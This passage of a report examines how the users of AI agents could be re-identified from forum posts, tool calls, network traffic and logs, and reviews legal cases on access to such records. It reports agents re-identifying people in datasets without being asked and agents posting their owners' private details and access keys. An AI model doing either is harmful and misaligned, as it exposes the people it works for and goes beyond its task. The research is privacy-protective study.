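People who link a forum account to a CV aren't trying to hide, and they probably reveal more in their posts than people who want to stay anonymous. Deleting the link afterwards doesn't change what they wrote, and it left in employers, personal interests and the names of people they knew. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these profiles were much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. Split Reddit accounts also make an attacker's task easier, because both halves come from one person behaving in one way, while someone with a secret second account may use it quite differently.

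They argue that this bias inflates recall but not the rate of wrong guesses, since a well-calibrated attacker should not guess wrongly more often about a stranger. That may be true for each account, but precision also depends on how many of the targets can be found at all. All 338 Hacker News users had a LinkedIn page. On a real forum, many users have no public profile that fits, and any name given to them is wrong.

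The table below shows the results of attacking 10,000 accounts if the attack works as well on findable people as it did on Hacker News and gives a name to 5 per cent of unfindable people. The 5 per cent is invented for illustration.

| Accounts whose owner can be found | Right names | Wrong names | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6,700 | 740 | 90% |
| 1 in 10 | 670 | 524 | 56% |
| 1 in 100 | 67 | 502 | 12% |

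An attacker can respond by accepting only the most confident matches. Lermen and colleagues calculate that their Reddit method would still find 9 per cent of the findable users at 90 per cent precision, even if only 1 account in 10,000 had a match. Their test was too small to establish this, because that precision requires wrongly naming only about one unfindable account in a million, and the test included only about 5,000 of them. Even if the method made no mistakes on those 5,000, its true error rate could be as high as about 6 in 10,000. At that rate, a search of a million accounts would produce 9 right names and about 600 wrong ones.

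Their estimates for larger numbers of accounts need similar caution. When they enlarged the Hacker News search from 1,000 accounts to 89,000, recall at 90 per cent precision fell only from 68 to 55 per cent, and they extended this line to estimate about 45 per cent for a million accounts. Rocher and colleagues' 2025 study found that such straight-line extrapolation can be badly wrong, though the study's own formula doesn't directly apply here because it assumes that the attacker always guesses. Still, the measured decline up to 89,000 accounts is slow, probably because the models rely on what people write about, which is more distinctive than how they write it.

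### Linking people without being asked

In all these experiments, somebody had set out to identify people. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) also tested whether agents would identify people during ordinary work. They invented pairs of small tables, each with ten records, such as a shop's customer list and an anonymous log of product reviews. Exactly one person appeared in both. In one version of the task, the user asked only a business question, such as whether people who write reviews spend more.

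Without being asked, Claude 4.5 identified the person who appeared in both tables in 77 per cent of these cases, OpenAI's o4-mini in 40 per cent and GPT-5 in 13 per cent. When the user asked for a match between the tables without naming anyone, the figures rose to 92, 48 and 85 per cent. An instruction to protect privacy cut unrequested linking to 7 per cent or less, but the agents then did slightly worse on the business question. The tables were tiny and always contained a match, so the results don't show how often this happens with real company data. They do show that a firm could re-identify someone unintentionally.

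Ko and colleagues also told agents to identify people in the old datasets. In the Netflix data, they gave an agent two slightly inaccurate ratings and asked it to find the right person among 1,000 subscribers. GPT-5 succeeded 79.2 per cent of the time, compared with 56 to 60 per cent for Narayanan and Shmatikov's method. Claude 4.5 succeeded 53.3 per cent of the time, and its results varied a lot between runs. With eight ratings, all of them were right at least 97 per cent of the time. The agents needed only plain instructions, while the older method took specialists to design and tune. But the full dataset was nearly 500 times larger than the group of 1,000 subscribers used in the test.

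The AOL searches test the sceptics' case more directly, because El Emam and colleagues had dismissed that attack as almost trivial when people search for their own names. Ko and colleagues removed histories in which users had identified themselves, then chose 40 that kept returning to the same places, jobs or unusual interests. They gave these to an agent with web search, which named 10 people whose public records fitted the searches. The 40 were chosen as promising cases and nobody checked the matches with the 10 people, so the result doesn't estimate how many AOL users could be identified. It does show that leaving out one's own name isn't enough to prevent identification.

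The agent had less success with chatbot conversations. From 30 ChatGPT conversations with names, email addresses and file paths removed, it identified one person, by combining an affiliation, a research topic and the dates of events in that person's career. The researchers could confirm the match because the conversations came from a group of at most 12 people in their own organisation. From the rest, the agent could produce only a rough description of the user. The sample is too small to generalise from, but the result suggests that much everyday text would not be enough for a stranger to identify its writer.

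### One wrong name in ten

Although accounts are this easy to identify, the matches are not accurate enough to replace a record of who is behind an agent. A precision of 90 per cent is alarming for privacy but poor for accountability. A fraudster who buys 7,440 names and sends each person a tailored message loses very little if 740 of them are wrong. If the police treated the same 7,440 people as suspects, 740 of them would be innocent.

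The agent picks someone because their job, city and interests fit the account, so a wrong match looks plausible, and rechecking those details will seem to confirm it. Even at 99 per cent precision, one name in every hundred is wrong, and Rocher and colleagues warn in the 2025 study that the errors may fall repeatedly on the same group of people.

The method also misses the people investigators most want to find. The agent gave no name for about a quarter of the Hacker News users, although none of them was trying to hide their identity. Someone planning a crime can write little, invent a biography, or borrow details from a real person, who then gets the blame.

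A name found this way can still be a useful lead, but El Emam and colleagues count a match as a re-identification only once somebody has verified it, for instance with the organisation that holds the original records. For an agent's user, that organisation is usually the deployer, which can confirm the name only if it has kept an identity link.

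## What do agents' own records reveal about their users?

A deployer that has deleted its identity link may still hold months of an agent's tool calls, and it isn't obvious how much these reveal about the user. An agent composes most of its own requests, so they may leave out much of what makes a person recognisable in text they typed themselves, such as the AOL searches and the forum posts. The studies that test agents' records directly date from 2025 and 2026. They mostly measure how well an observer can guess facts about a user, such as religion or occupation, and seldom whether the observer can find the user's name.

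### Tool calls

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?*, tested what a company could infer from an agent's tool calls without seeing the user's conversation with the agent. The company might run a tool server, a program that offers agents a function such as flight search. Or it might run a gateway that all of an agent's calls pass through. The test worked as follows:

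1. The researchers invented 1,000 adults in 26 countries, matching the group to official statistics on age, income, health and so on. Each person had 17 attributes. Thirteen were general, such as citizenship and occupation, and four were identifying details (name, email address, phone number and government ID number).
2. For each person, a language model wrote four tasks that the person might give an agent, in travel, health, shopping and career learning.
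3. Another model played the person, and an agent carried out the tasks with real tools on 25 servers. This produced 67,950 tool calls.
4. An attacker, also a language model, read the calls from one task and had to guess all 17 attributes. For comparison, the same model guessed without seeing any calls.

The attacker got 26.25 per cent of the attributes right, against 17.97 per cent for blind guessing. Without the identifying details, which the attacker almost never got right, the figures were about 34 per cent and at most 24 per cent. The attacker did best on citizenship (58 per cent) and religion (50 per cent). Always answering "China" for citizenship would have been right roughly a quarter of the time, because the invented group had about the same share of Chinese members as the real population of those countries. The attack cost 46 dollars for all 4,000 tasks, or a little over a cent each.

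Duan and colleagues also hid parts of the calls to see which ones mattered.

| What the attacker saw | Attributes guessed correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.97% |
| Tool names, their documentation and the order of calls | 14.53% |
| The same, plus the arguments | 27.71% |
| The same, plus the results but not the arguments | 24.54% |
| Everything | 26.25% |

The tool calls' arguments leaked the most because they contain what the user wants, including places, dates and budgets. The results contain some of the same information, but a hotel search also returns many hotels the user will never stay in, which may be why adding the results to the arguments didn't help the attacker. The names and order of the tools were worse than useless to this attacker. A log with no arguments or results would have revealed little in this test, but it would also be of little use to an auditor who needs to check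 whether the agent bought the right ticket.

Linking a user's tasks together helped the attacker more than seeing a whole task did. The attacker got 24.24 per cent right from the calls that reached one server, 26.25 per cent from a complete task, and 32.77 per cent from all four of a person's tasks. A stable pseudonym would let an observer link a person's tasks in this way.

The attacker rarely guessed identifying details. It had 16,000 chances and succeeded 35 times, with 34 names and one phone number. The experiment's design made a low success rate likely. Duan and colleagues had barred the tasks from mentioning names, contact details or ID numbers, so the attacker could hardly find them in the calls, and it couldn't look them up because the people didn't exist. An attacker who worked out that a real user was a Buddhist dentist in a particular town could search for dentists there, much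 as Lermen and colleagues' agent searched the web for people who fitted a forum profile. A call that books a real flight also has the passenger's name among its arguments.

A stranger would probably also struggle to identify a user from the calls in a single task. In a variant of the attack, the model guessed only the attributes that the calls seemed to support, about 17 per cent of them, and was still right only 46 per cent of the time. A search based on such a profile would often lead to the wrong person. Lermen and colleagues could draw on everything a user had posted, and an attacker would probably need a similarly long history from an agent. How long is unclear, because a model that knew each person's profile wrote the tasks, and real users may reveal more or less.

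### What the network shows

Without reading any tool calls, an internet provider or an employer's IT department can usually see which websites a computer contacts, and when, even though encryption hides the pages. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2025) examines agents that run on the user's own machine, which some people prefer for privacy. Such an agent visits 70 to 140 sites in a short burst to answer one question.

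Jeong and colleagues showed a language model five questions, each with the list of sites an agent had visited to answer it. They then gave it new lists and asked it to reconstruct the questions behind them. Another model scored how well the reconstructed questions matched the real ones on a scale from 0 to 1, giving 0.77 for the goal and 0.52 for the specific subject. An observer would therefore be more likely to learn, for example, that somebody was looking for medical treatment than to learn which treatment.

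To test how much an attacker could infer over time, the researchers simulated a week of questions from invented people with 32 traits each. After three sessions, the attacker accurately inferred 6 to 10 traits for most of these people. After seven sessions, it usually inferred 12 to 14, and at most 19. It scored highest on health insurance (0.98) and veteran status (0.90), but most American adults have insurance and aren't veterans, so guessing the most common answer would also score well on both. The researchers had also deliberately written some of each person's traits into the questions.

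Agents could leak less than this with little loss in the quality of their reports. When Jeong and colleagues cut the number of sites an agent visited to a tenth, a model's rating of its reports barely changed (from 8.55 to 8.54), while the score for recovering the user's goal fell from 0.77 to 0.61.

When an agent runs on a company's servers, the user's internet provider sees only encrypted traffic to and from that company. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) found in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* that even this traffic has recognisable patterns. When an agent makes an image, for example, a little text arrives, then nothing for a while, then a large download. Using only the sizes and timing of the data, their program could tell 86.7 per cent of the time which of 50 specialised agents somebody was using.

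Software engineers and medical researchers use different agents, so Zhang and colleagues then inferred users' occupations, sorted into 12 broad categories. Their method's top three guesses included the right category for 73.9 per cent of simulated users in jobs where language models are most useful, and for 58.9 per cent across all jobs. Three random guesses would include the right category 25 per cent of the time. The figure for 49 real people was 69.1 per cent, but this test relied on which agents they preferred, so it doesn't show that the whole attack works on real traffic.

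Neither attack reveals the user's name, but the observers best placed to carry them out already know it. An internet provider has its customers' names in its billing records, and an employer knows which employee uses which computer. A pseudonym in the deployer's log doesn't protect the user from either of them.

### How far does the older evidence carry over?

The table compares agents' records with the three kinds of data that researchers have attacked most thoroughly.

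| | Bitcoin payments | Phone locations | Netflix ratings | Agent records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How long they last | Permanently | As long as any app company or broker keeps a copy | Permanently, once people had downloaded them | Until the deployer and every service delete their copies |
| Who can see them | Anyone | Anyone who buys them, and sometimes anyone who asks for a sample | Anyone, after the release | The deployer, and each service for its own part |
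| Stable label | An address, which the user can change for each payment | An advertising ID | One number per subscriber | Depends on the design: one per session, per service or per agent |
| What they contain | Addresses, amounts, times | Places, times | Films, stars, dates | Requests in words, arguments, results, exact times, and often names |
| Named data to match against | Exchanges' customer files | Address registers, company websites | Public film reviews | Services' customer files, and almost anything on the open web |

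The second row is the main reason for optimism, since a stranger can't simply download an agent's records. The last two rows are less reassuring, because an agent's request may contain facts that anyone can look up. Jeong and colleagues also cite a study of real browsing data in which as few as four websites were enough to single out most users. This may not hold for research agents, which choose most of the sites themselves and might choose the same ones for anyone who asked the same question.

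One system does put agents on a public, permanent ledger. ERC-8004 is a standard for registering agents on blockchains related to Ethereum, a network best known for its digital currency. According to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), each agent receives a number in an identity registry, and a second registry collects feedback about it. This reproduces the conditions that exposed Bitcoin users, except that the registries don't record the agent's tool calls. There is also little to attack so far, since two studies reported in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) found that many registrations were placeholders or showed little sign of a working agent.

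### A month of records

The following example, whose details and numbers are all invented, illustrates how much a stable label matters. Suppose a parent in a city of 400,000 adults uses one agent throughout November 2026.

| Date | Request | What the entry reveals by itself | With a new identifier for each service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Nov | Pharmacy: blood-glucose test strips, to collect from a locker | One of about 8,000 people who buy them | Still one of 8,000 |
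| 9 Nov | Flat search: two bedrooms, under £1,100 a month, near Hillside Primary School, from January | One of about 40 people looking for such a flat | Still one of 40, unless somebody compares it with the school's record |
| 16 Nov | Hillside Primary School: a place for a seven-year-old from January, with the names of parent and child | Names the user | Names the user, but only in the school's file |
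| 24 Nov | Employer's travel site: train to Leeds, staff number 20718 | Names the user to the employer | Names the user, but only in the employer's file |

Neither the pharmacy nor the flat-search site has the parent's name. But if all four services see the identifier agent-47c1, anyone who obtains their records can link the name in the school's file to the other three. The employer could do the same with its staff number, and learn that a named employee buys glucose strips and is about to move house.

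Even without the school and the employer, the pharmacy and the flat-search site could together greatly narrow down who the parent might be. If buying test strips is unrelated to looking for flats, fewer than one other person on average would match both entries. But to get a name, the two companies would still need someone who knew the parent, or a list of people looking for flats near the school.

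If the agent uses a different identifier at each service, a design some researchers favour, the pharmacy's record is again one among 8,000, because nothing in it matches the other records. The school and the employer still know who the user is, but they would have known that anyway. The flat search is harder to protect because it mentions Hillside and January, and a primary school probably gets only a handful of applications for a seven-year-old to start mid-year. A school secretary who saw the search could make a good guess at the family without any identifier.

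The separation also depends on how much the agent discloses. If it told the pharmacy that the strips were for a child starting at Hillside in January, the pharmacy order would be as exposed as the flat search. The deployer, which issued all four identifiers, can always link the month's records.

In China's national system, an agent's identifier is public and identical at every service, so services that cooperate can combine their records into a profile of the agent. The state's registry keeps the user's name out of this profile, but He and colleagues also concede that an agent whose actions are self-revealing, such as one "booking one household's appointments", still exposes its user, and that "no identity architecture can prevent that". They add that services never see the label that connects a user's agents, so identifying the user of one agent doesn't automatically expose the others, except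 for sub-agents that share its key.

This seems right, and it would apply to any of the proposed identifiers. The design still determines how much else a single revealing request exposes. In the example, the school application exposes the whole month under one design and only itself under the other.

### Are agents harder to recognise than people?

Users are probably harder to recognise in some respects when an agent browses for them. Websites often recognise visitors by their browser settings or by the way they type and move the mouse, and an agent replaces many of these signals with its own. For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a test website where seven browsing agents and 56 students booked flights, shopped and posted on a forum. Agents with the same browser settings could still be told apart by their behaviour. For example, some paste text in one go, and others jump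 straight to a button without moving the mouse across the page.

But these habits come from the product, so all its users share them. A website can learn which company's agent is visiting, but it no longer sees the user's own typing rhythm. Wang and colleagues didn't try to tell apart two users of the same agent. An agent that runs in the user's own browser may still reveal that browser's settings.

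An agent's behaviour can also be a poor guide to what its user wanted. In *Behind the Prompt*, Dastidar (2026) examined 370,000 posts by 47,000 agents on a social platform for agents, and argues that nobody can tell from a single post whether the agent's owner asked for it, because a hidden instruction could always have produced the same text. Some of what an observer infers about a user may therefore describe only the model.

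The best evidence that agents differ from one another comes from Moltbook, a social network that opened in January 2026, where agents post and their owners can only watch. An owner claims an agent by posting from a Twitter account, so anyone can see whose agent it is. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 10,659 agents with their owners' tweets on 43 features, including topics, political leanings, mood and sentence length. The agents resembled their own owners more than they resembled randomly chosen people, even when the owners had written no public description for their agents. Luo and colleagues think agents pick up their owners' habits from everyday use, including from files on the owner's computer.

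34.6 per cent of the agents had posted personal information about their owners that wasn't in the agent's public description, ranging from the owner's job to health and financial problems. Agents that resembled their owners more closely were slightly more likely to do this. The count came from a language model, and the posts came from the site's first week, when its users were presumably enthusiasts. An agent that books flights also has fewer occasions to talk about its owner than one told to post on a social network.

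*The Moltbook Files* (2026), which collected 232,000 posts and 2.2 million comments from the site, found that some agents had posted access keys, password-like strings and seed phrases, the lists of words that can restore a cryptocurrency wallet. *Form Without Function* (2026) searched the site for email addresses, phone numbers and cryptocurrency addresses, though it couldn't always confirm that a string was what it appeared to be. A Bitcoin address in an agent's post would let an analyst start linking the owner's payments.

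Agents seem to hide how people do things better than they hide what people want. This leaves users with less privacy overall, because what they want is often more distinctive. Someone looking for a flat without an agent might click around for an hour and leave a vague trail, while a request to an agent gives the rent, school and month they want in one line.

### Real users of real systems

No one seems to have published a case of re-identifying real users from the records of a deployed agent-identity system. This is weak evidence that such systems are safe, because hardly any are in use. He et al. wrote before the Chinese system's planned launch and report no data from it. ERC-8004 is running but mostly empty. Luo et al. had nobody to re-identify, because Moltbook publishes the link between agent and owner. The closest cases involve text from people's conversations with AI systems. For example,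 Ko et al.'s agent identified one ChatGPT user.

There are also no standard tests yet. On 1 October, MLCommons, an industry group that runs widely used AI benchmarks, published a draft list of 25 ways agents can mishandle personal information. It hopes to turn the list into benchmarks in 2027 (Rijo, 2026, *MLCommons catalogues 25 privacy risks posed by AI agents*).

Until such systems are in wide use, the best guide may be how agents connect to the internet today. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents aren't inherently more anonymous than people, because they use many of the same accounts and networks and leave many of the same traces. Their users are protected mostly because different companies hold different parts of the evidence.

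## Who can get hold of the records, or of the link to a name?

The company that holds a user's name can identify the user directly, and so can anyone who obtains that company's files. The table shows who holds what in the invented example of the flight to Oslo, and adds a news site the agent read along the way and a national registry like China's.

| Holder | What its files contain | How it gets from an agent's record to a name |
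|---|---|---|
| Deployer | The whole activity log and the account table | Looks up user-58301 |
| Airline | Its own part of the log and the passenger's details | Looks up the booking |
| News site | The agent identifier, the pages fetched and the times | It can't without help from another holder |
| Payment firm | The card token, the amount and the seller | Looks up the card, or asks the bank that issued it |
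| Registry | The link between each agent and its user | Opens the link |

Someone who steals the news site's log learns which pages agent-9f27 read, and someone who steals the deployer's files learns who sent it and why. A registry's files may not show what any agent did, but they would let a thief attach names to everyone else's records. Employees can also leak these files, a buyer can acquire them along with the company, and courts and police can demand them.

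### Theft, bribery and sale

From 2007, South Korean law required large websites to verify the identity of anyone who wanted to post a comment, in the hope of reducing abuse. From 2009 the rule covered sites with more than 100,000 visitors a day. Sites usually checked users against the registration number that each citizen receives for life. Users could still post under a nickname, but the company kept the link to their identity, much as in the proposals for agents.

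In July 2011 hackers broke into SK Communications, which ran the portal Nate and the social network Cyworld, and took the details of about 35 million accounts in a country of about 50 million people. The details included names, phone numbers and email addresses, along with encrypted passwords and registration numbers. The rule required large sites to keep records of their identity checks until six months after a comment was removed, so they had to keep them indefinitely if the comment stayed up. It wasn't the only reason there was so much to steal, because Korean websites had collected registration numbers long before the rule.

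The Constitutional Court unanimously struck the rule down in August 2012. It saw no clear fall in unlawful posts, partly because users could move to foreign sites. It also held that the rule discouraged lawful speech and exposed users to leaks, even though the authorities could usually trace an offender through an internet address instead. The ruling is some evidence of how large a target for attackers such a rule can create and how easily people can avoid it. It doesn't show that a court would reject identifiers for agents that book flights, because courts tend to protect anonymous speech more strongly than anonymous shopping.

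Insiders can get the same files without breaking in. In May 2025 Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed overseas customer-support staff to copy customers' records. The theft affected 69,461 people. The records included names, home addresses, images of identity documents and transaction histories, which the criminals wanted so that they could pose as Coinbase and trick customers into handing over their money. Coinbase had avoided creating a single visible cluster of Bitcoin addresses, which hid its customers from people who analyse the blockchain, but support staff could still open customers' files. An agent deployer's support staff would need similar access to deal with a complaint about a wrong ticket.

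Records can also pass to a new owner when a company is sold. The genetic-testing firm 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, and that summer a non-profit led by its co-founder bought it, including the data of about 15 million customers. More than two dozen states had gone to court, arguing that the company couldn't sell such data without each customer's consent. The buyer promised to follow the existing privacy policy. A buyer of a bankrupt deployer would get both the activity logs and the account table, and might not make the same promise.

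### The ChatGPT logs

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand evidence from the other before trial, a process called discovery. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 over the use of its articles to build AI products. The Times and several other news organisations wanted ChatGPT's logs to see how often the chatbot reproduced their work, even though its users were not being sued.

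On 13 May 2025 a magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to keep all the output logs it would otherwise delete, including conversations that users had deleted themselves. The order overrode the company's promise to delete, even though the dispute was not the users' own. In June the district judge, Sidney Stein, left the order in place. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he thought it reasonable to infer that some users would delete their chats because they had been infringing copyright. The two sides later agreed to end the duty as of 26 September, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*, but OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside.

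The news organisations first asked for 120 million conversations, then settled for a sample of 20 million. They had estimated that between 0.001 and 0.006 per cent of ChatGPT conversations were likely to be relevant, which is 200 to 1,200 of the sample. OpenAI (2025) offered to search for those and hand over only the results. In November, Judge Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million, after removing identifying details. OpenAI objected that people use ChatGPT to draft intimate letters and ask about their immigration status, and called the order one of the largest transfers of private information a federal court had ever approved. Techdirt complained in *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* (2025) that nobody had notified or consulted the users.

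Judge Stein upheld the order in January 2026, as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports. OpenAI had relied on a case about wiretapped phone calls, but he considered ChatGPT users' privacy interest weaker than that of the people wiretapped, because the users had voluntarily given their conversations to OpenAI, which kept them in the normal course of business. A court could describe an agent's activity log the same way.

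Removing the identifying details also caused a dispute. The news organisations (News Plaintiffs, 2026) say that OpenAI used an AI tool to make more than 19 billion redactions in the version it delivered in December 2025. Judge Wang calculated that this was over a thousand per conversation and called the data "unusable". OpenAI delivered a version with fewer redactions on 22 January, but the plaintiffs say that it still hid some of the names and web domains they needed to search for. Blurring location data likewise protects privacy but makes the data less useful.

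It is uncertain whether the lighter version protects the users. Ko and colleagues tested too few similarly cleaned conversations to estimate how often writers could be identified, but even a very low rate would matter. If one conversation in 10,000 identified its writer, 2,000 conversations in the sample would do so. The main protection is probably the court's protective order, which bars the lawyers from using the chats for anything outside the case.

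OpenAI complained that other plaintiffs in the combined cases also wanted to inspect all 20 million logs. In March 2026 Judge Wang ordered it to produce another 88 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Most of these seem to have come from a set of 78 million conversations that OpenAI had stripped of personal details by June 2023 for its own tests. A court can therefore order a company to hand over a copy it made for a different purpose.

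In July the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI, alleging that it had misled the court about what it could search and had deleted billions of conversations, some of them after the preservation order. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the allegations were "blatantly false" (*News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, 2026), and it opposed the motion in August. If the plaintiffs are right, the deletions obstructed the case but also protected the privacy of millions of users.

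PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that its expert found only 24 word-for-word copies in the 20 million conversations, or about one in 830,000. The plaintiffs reply that OpenAI skewed the sample by replacing about a tenth of it. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) explains that in November 2026 Judge Stein had not yet ruled on the main question, whether training on the articles was lawful.

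An agent's logs could end up in court in the same way. If an airline sued a deployer over thousands of faulty bookings, its lawyers would have good reason to ask for a large sample of bookings, and most of the travellers in it would have had no problem with theirs. Any law that made deployers keep logs for longer would give the lawyers more records to request.

### What American police can demand

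The Fourth Amendment to the US constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and police normally need a warrant, which a judge grants only on probable cause. In the 1970s the Supreme Court held that this protection didn't cover bank records or the numbers a person dials, because the customer had already revealed them to a company. Under this "third-party doctrine", police could get such records with a subpoena, a demand that doesn't require probable cause. Applied strictly, the doctrine would leave a deployer's logs with almost no constitutional protection.

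The court limited the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). The FBI had obtained months of records showing which phone masts a robbery suspect's phone had used. The court held that obtaining them was a search, because such records reveal a person's whole pattern of movement and people can't take part in modern life without producing them.

*Chatrie v. United States* concerned location data that at first had no names attached. After a man robbed a credit union in Virginia in May 2019, police obtained a warrant for Google's records of phones nearby. As set out in the US Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the police were to proceed in this way:

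1. Google handed over locations, without names, for every phone within 150 metres of the credit union from half an hour before the robbery to half an hour after it.
2. The police narrowed the list, and Google gave them the remaining phones' movements over two hours, including outside the 150 metres, still without names.
3. The police narrowed the list again, and Google supplied names and phone numbers for those left.

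Google eventually named three people. One was Okello Chatrie, whose phone had arrived about ten minutes before the robbery and gone towards a residential area straight after it. Google held both the pseudonyms and the links to identities, so the police didn't need a telephone directory or a list of home addresses.

On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that obtaining the location data was a search, even though the police had asked for only two hours of it. The third-party doctrine didn't apply, because location history is even more revealing than phone-mast records, and sharing it with Google is "the automatic price of conventional cell-phone usage", in words quoted by Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026).

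The ruling doesn't make such warrants illegal. The court sent the case back to the appeals court, the Fourth Circuit, to decide whether the warrant was justified at each step, so removing the names doesn't seem to put the first step outside the Fourth Amendment. Justice Jackson would have decided that question immediately, and the National Constitution Center's *Justices say police access to geofence data falls under Fourth Amendment protection* quotes her singling out the second and third steps. UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* notes that the court also didn't decide whether prosecutors could use the evidence anyway because the police had acted in good faith, as the trial court had ruled.

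The majority likened location history to emails, documents, photographs and calendars, which people reasonably regard as their own even when a company stores them. This comparison may be the most useful part of the decision for agents. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records* says it suggests that the reasoning extends beyond location. An instruction to be in Oslo by 11 for an interview is much like a calendar entry or an email, so police would probably need a warrant to get it.

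Other parts of the record seem to have less legal protection. TeachPrivacy, a blog on privacy law, describes the third-party doctrine as dying slowly, but the court distinguished the old cases on bank records and dialled numbers instead of overruling them. A payment firm's record of £164 paid to an airline is very close to a bank record. The link to a name may be the least protected part. A federal law from 1986 lets police use a subpoena to get a customer's name, address and means of payment from a communications provider. It is unclear whether the law covers every deployer, but if it does, the name is much easier to get than the log.

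Suppose a forum hands the police its own log, which shows that agent-9f27 posted a threat at 21:40. The police then subpoena the deployer for the name behind agent-9f27. They have identified the user without a warrant and without reading anything the user typed. Accountability proposals are meant to make this possible, but the same two steps would also identify the user if agent-9f27 had booked a hall for a protest.

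The Fourth Amendment also restricts only governments. It wouldn't have stopped the news organisations from getting the ChatGPT logs, and it doesn't stop a data broker from selling what it has. American agencies have bought location data from brokers, whereas *Chatrie* was about data that police demanded from a company.

### When does a code count as personal data in the EU?

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), by contrast, applies to records about a person who can be identified. Whoever holds such a record needs a lawful reason to keep it, has to secure it, and must usually give the person a copy on request. Under Recital 26, which explains the definition of personal data, data under a pseudonym is still personal if somebody could use additional information to attribute it to a person. The test covers all the means that the holder or anybody else is reasonably likely to use,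 given the cost, the time and the available technology. The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data.

This leaves open whether data can be personal for the company with the identity link but not for a company without it. The Court of Justice of the EU answered this question in *EDPS v SRB* in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from the shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank. It replaced their names with random codes and sent some of the comments to Deloitte, which was valuing the bank. Only the SRB could link the codes to names, according to datenschutz notizen's *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement*. The EU's data protection supervisor found that the SRB should have told people that Deloitte would receive their comments.

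The court held that data under a pseudonym isn't automatically personal for everyone. Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice Clarifies the Concept of Personal Data* explains that this depends on circumstances such as whether the recipient can reasonably identify the person. But the court agreed with the supervisor that the SRB had to tell people about Deloitte, whether or not Deloitte could identify them. The SRB had the names, so for it the comments were always personal data. The case was about a regulation for EU institutions, but Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* notes that the GDPR has identical definitions, so the ruling matters for companies too.

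A deployer is in the SRB's position, so its logs are personal data and it should tell users which services receive their agents' records, even if those records identify users only by a code.

The news site in the table is in Deloitte's position, or perhaps a worse one. In *Breyer* (2016), a German man objected that government websites stored his internet address. The websites couldn't tell who he was, but his internet provider could, and after a cyberattack the websites could ask the authorities to get his name from the provider. The Court of Justice held that a legal route like this can make the address personal data for the website. An agent identifier meant to let a wronged service reach the user through an authority looks very similar. If the same reasoning applies, the better an accountability scheme works, the more likely it is that every service's log of agent identifiers is personal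 data.

The news site would have a stronger case that its log isn't personal data if it received a code that no other service sees, and if nobody would reveal the name behind that code at its request. Even then, someone might be able to identify users from the log. Lermen and colleagues' agent identified Hacker News users for a few dollars each, and it is hard to argue that nobody is reasonably likely to use such a cheap method. If the site passed the log to a company that had the names, such as the airline, the log would be personal data in that company's hands.

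The European Commission wants to settle the matter by making the definition of personal data depend on who holds the information. Under its proposal, part of the Digital Omnibus package of November 2025, information wouldn't be personal for an organisation that couldn't itself identify the person, even if somebody who received it later could (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). A service with only agent identifiers could then often keep, analyse or sell its log without applying the GDPR.

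The member states disagreed. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that in October 2026 they settled on a joint position that keeps the existing definition and adds wording on pseudonymisation. Members of the European Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the GDPR changes, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a site that scores them for their effect on privacy. Both institutions have to agree before anything changes, so for now a service has to work from Recital 26 and the court's rulings.

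### Who gains from a route to a name?

Governments can also change the rules after people have handed over their data. From March 2020, phones using Singapore's contact-tracing system, TraceTogether, exchanged codes with nearby phones. The codes changed every few minutes, and only the health ministry could convert them into phone numbers. The government had said that it would use the data only to trace infections. In January 2021 it told parliament that the police could demand the data under ordinary criminal law and had already done so in a murder case. After protests, parliament passed a law limiting police use to seven kinds of serious crime. Although the changing codes worked as intended, they couldn't protect users from the ministry, which could still link the codes to their phone numbers.

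Critics of identity systems argue that the records help a government much more than they help victims. A government can use subpoenas and warrants or pass a new law, while someone who has lost £400 has to persuade an official to act, at least under the Chinese system. A South Korean case from the years of the real-name rule fits this argument. In 2010 the culture minister complained of defamation over a joke clip that made the skater Kim Yuna appear to dodge his hug. The police asked Naver, the country's largest portal, about a user who had posted the clip, and Naver gave them the user's name and contact details without a court order. The minister later withdrew the complaint. The user sued Naver and won a small sum on appeal, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2016.

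But a victim can't sue a person nobody can name, as He and colleagues argue. Still, finding the name doesn't have to go through the state or require identifying everyone in advance. In the United States, a victim can sue an unknown person as "John Doe" and ask the court to order a website or internet provider to identify them. Under a widely copied test that a New Jersey appeals court set out in 2001, the anonymous person first gets notice and a chance to object, and the victim has to show evidence of a valid claim. Private routes can be abused too. Film companies have used this procedure in bulk to identify thousands of people they accuse of illegal downloading.

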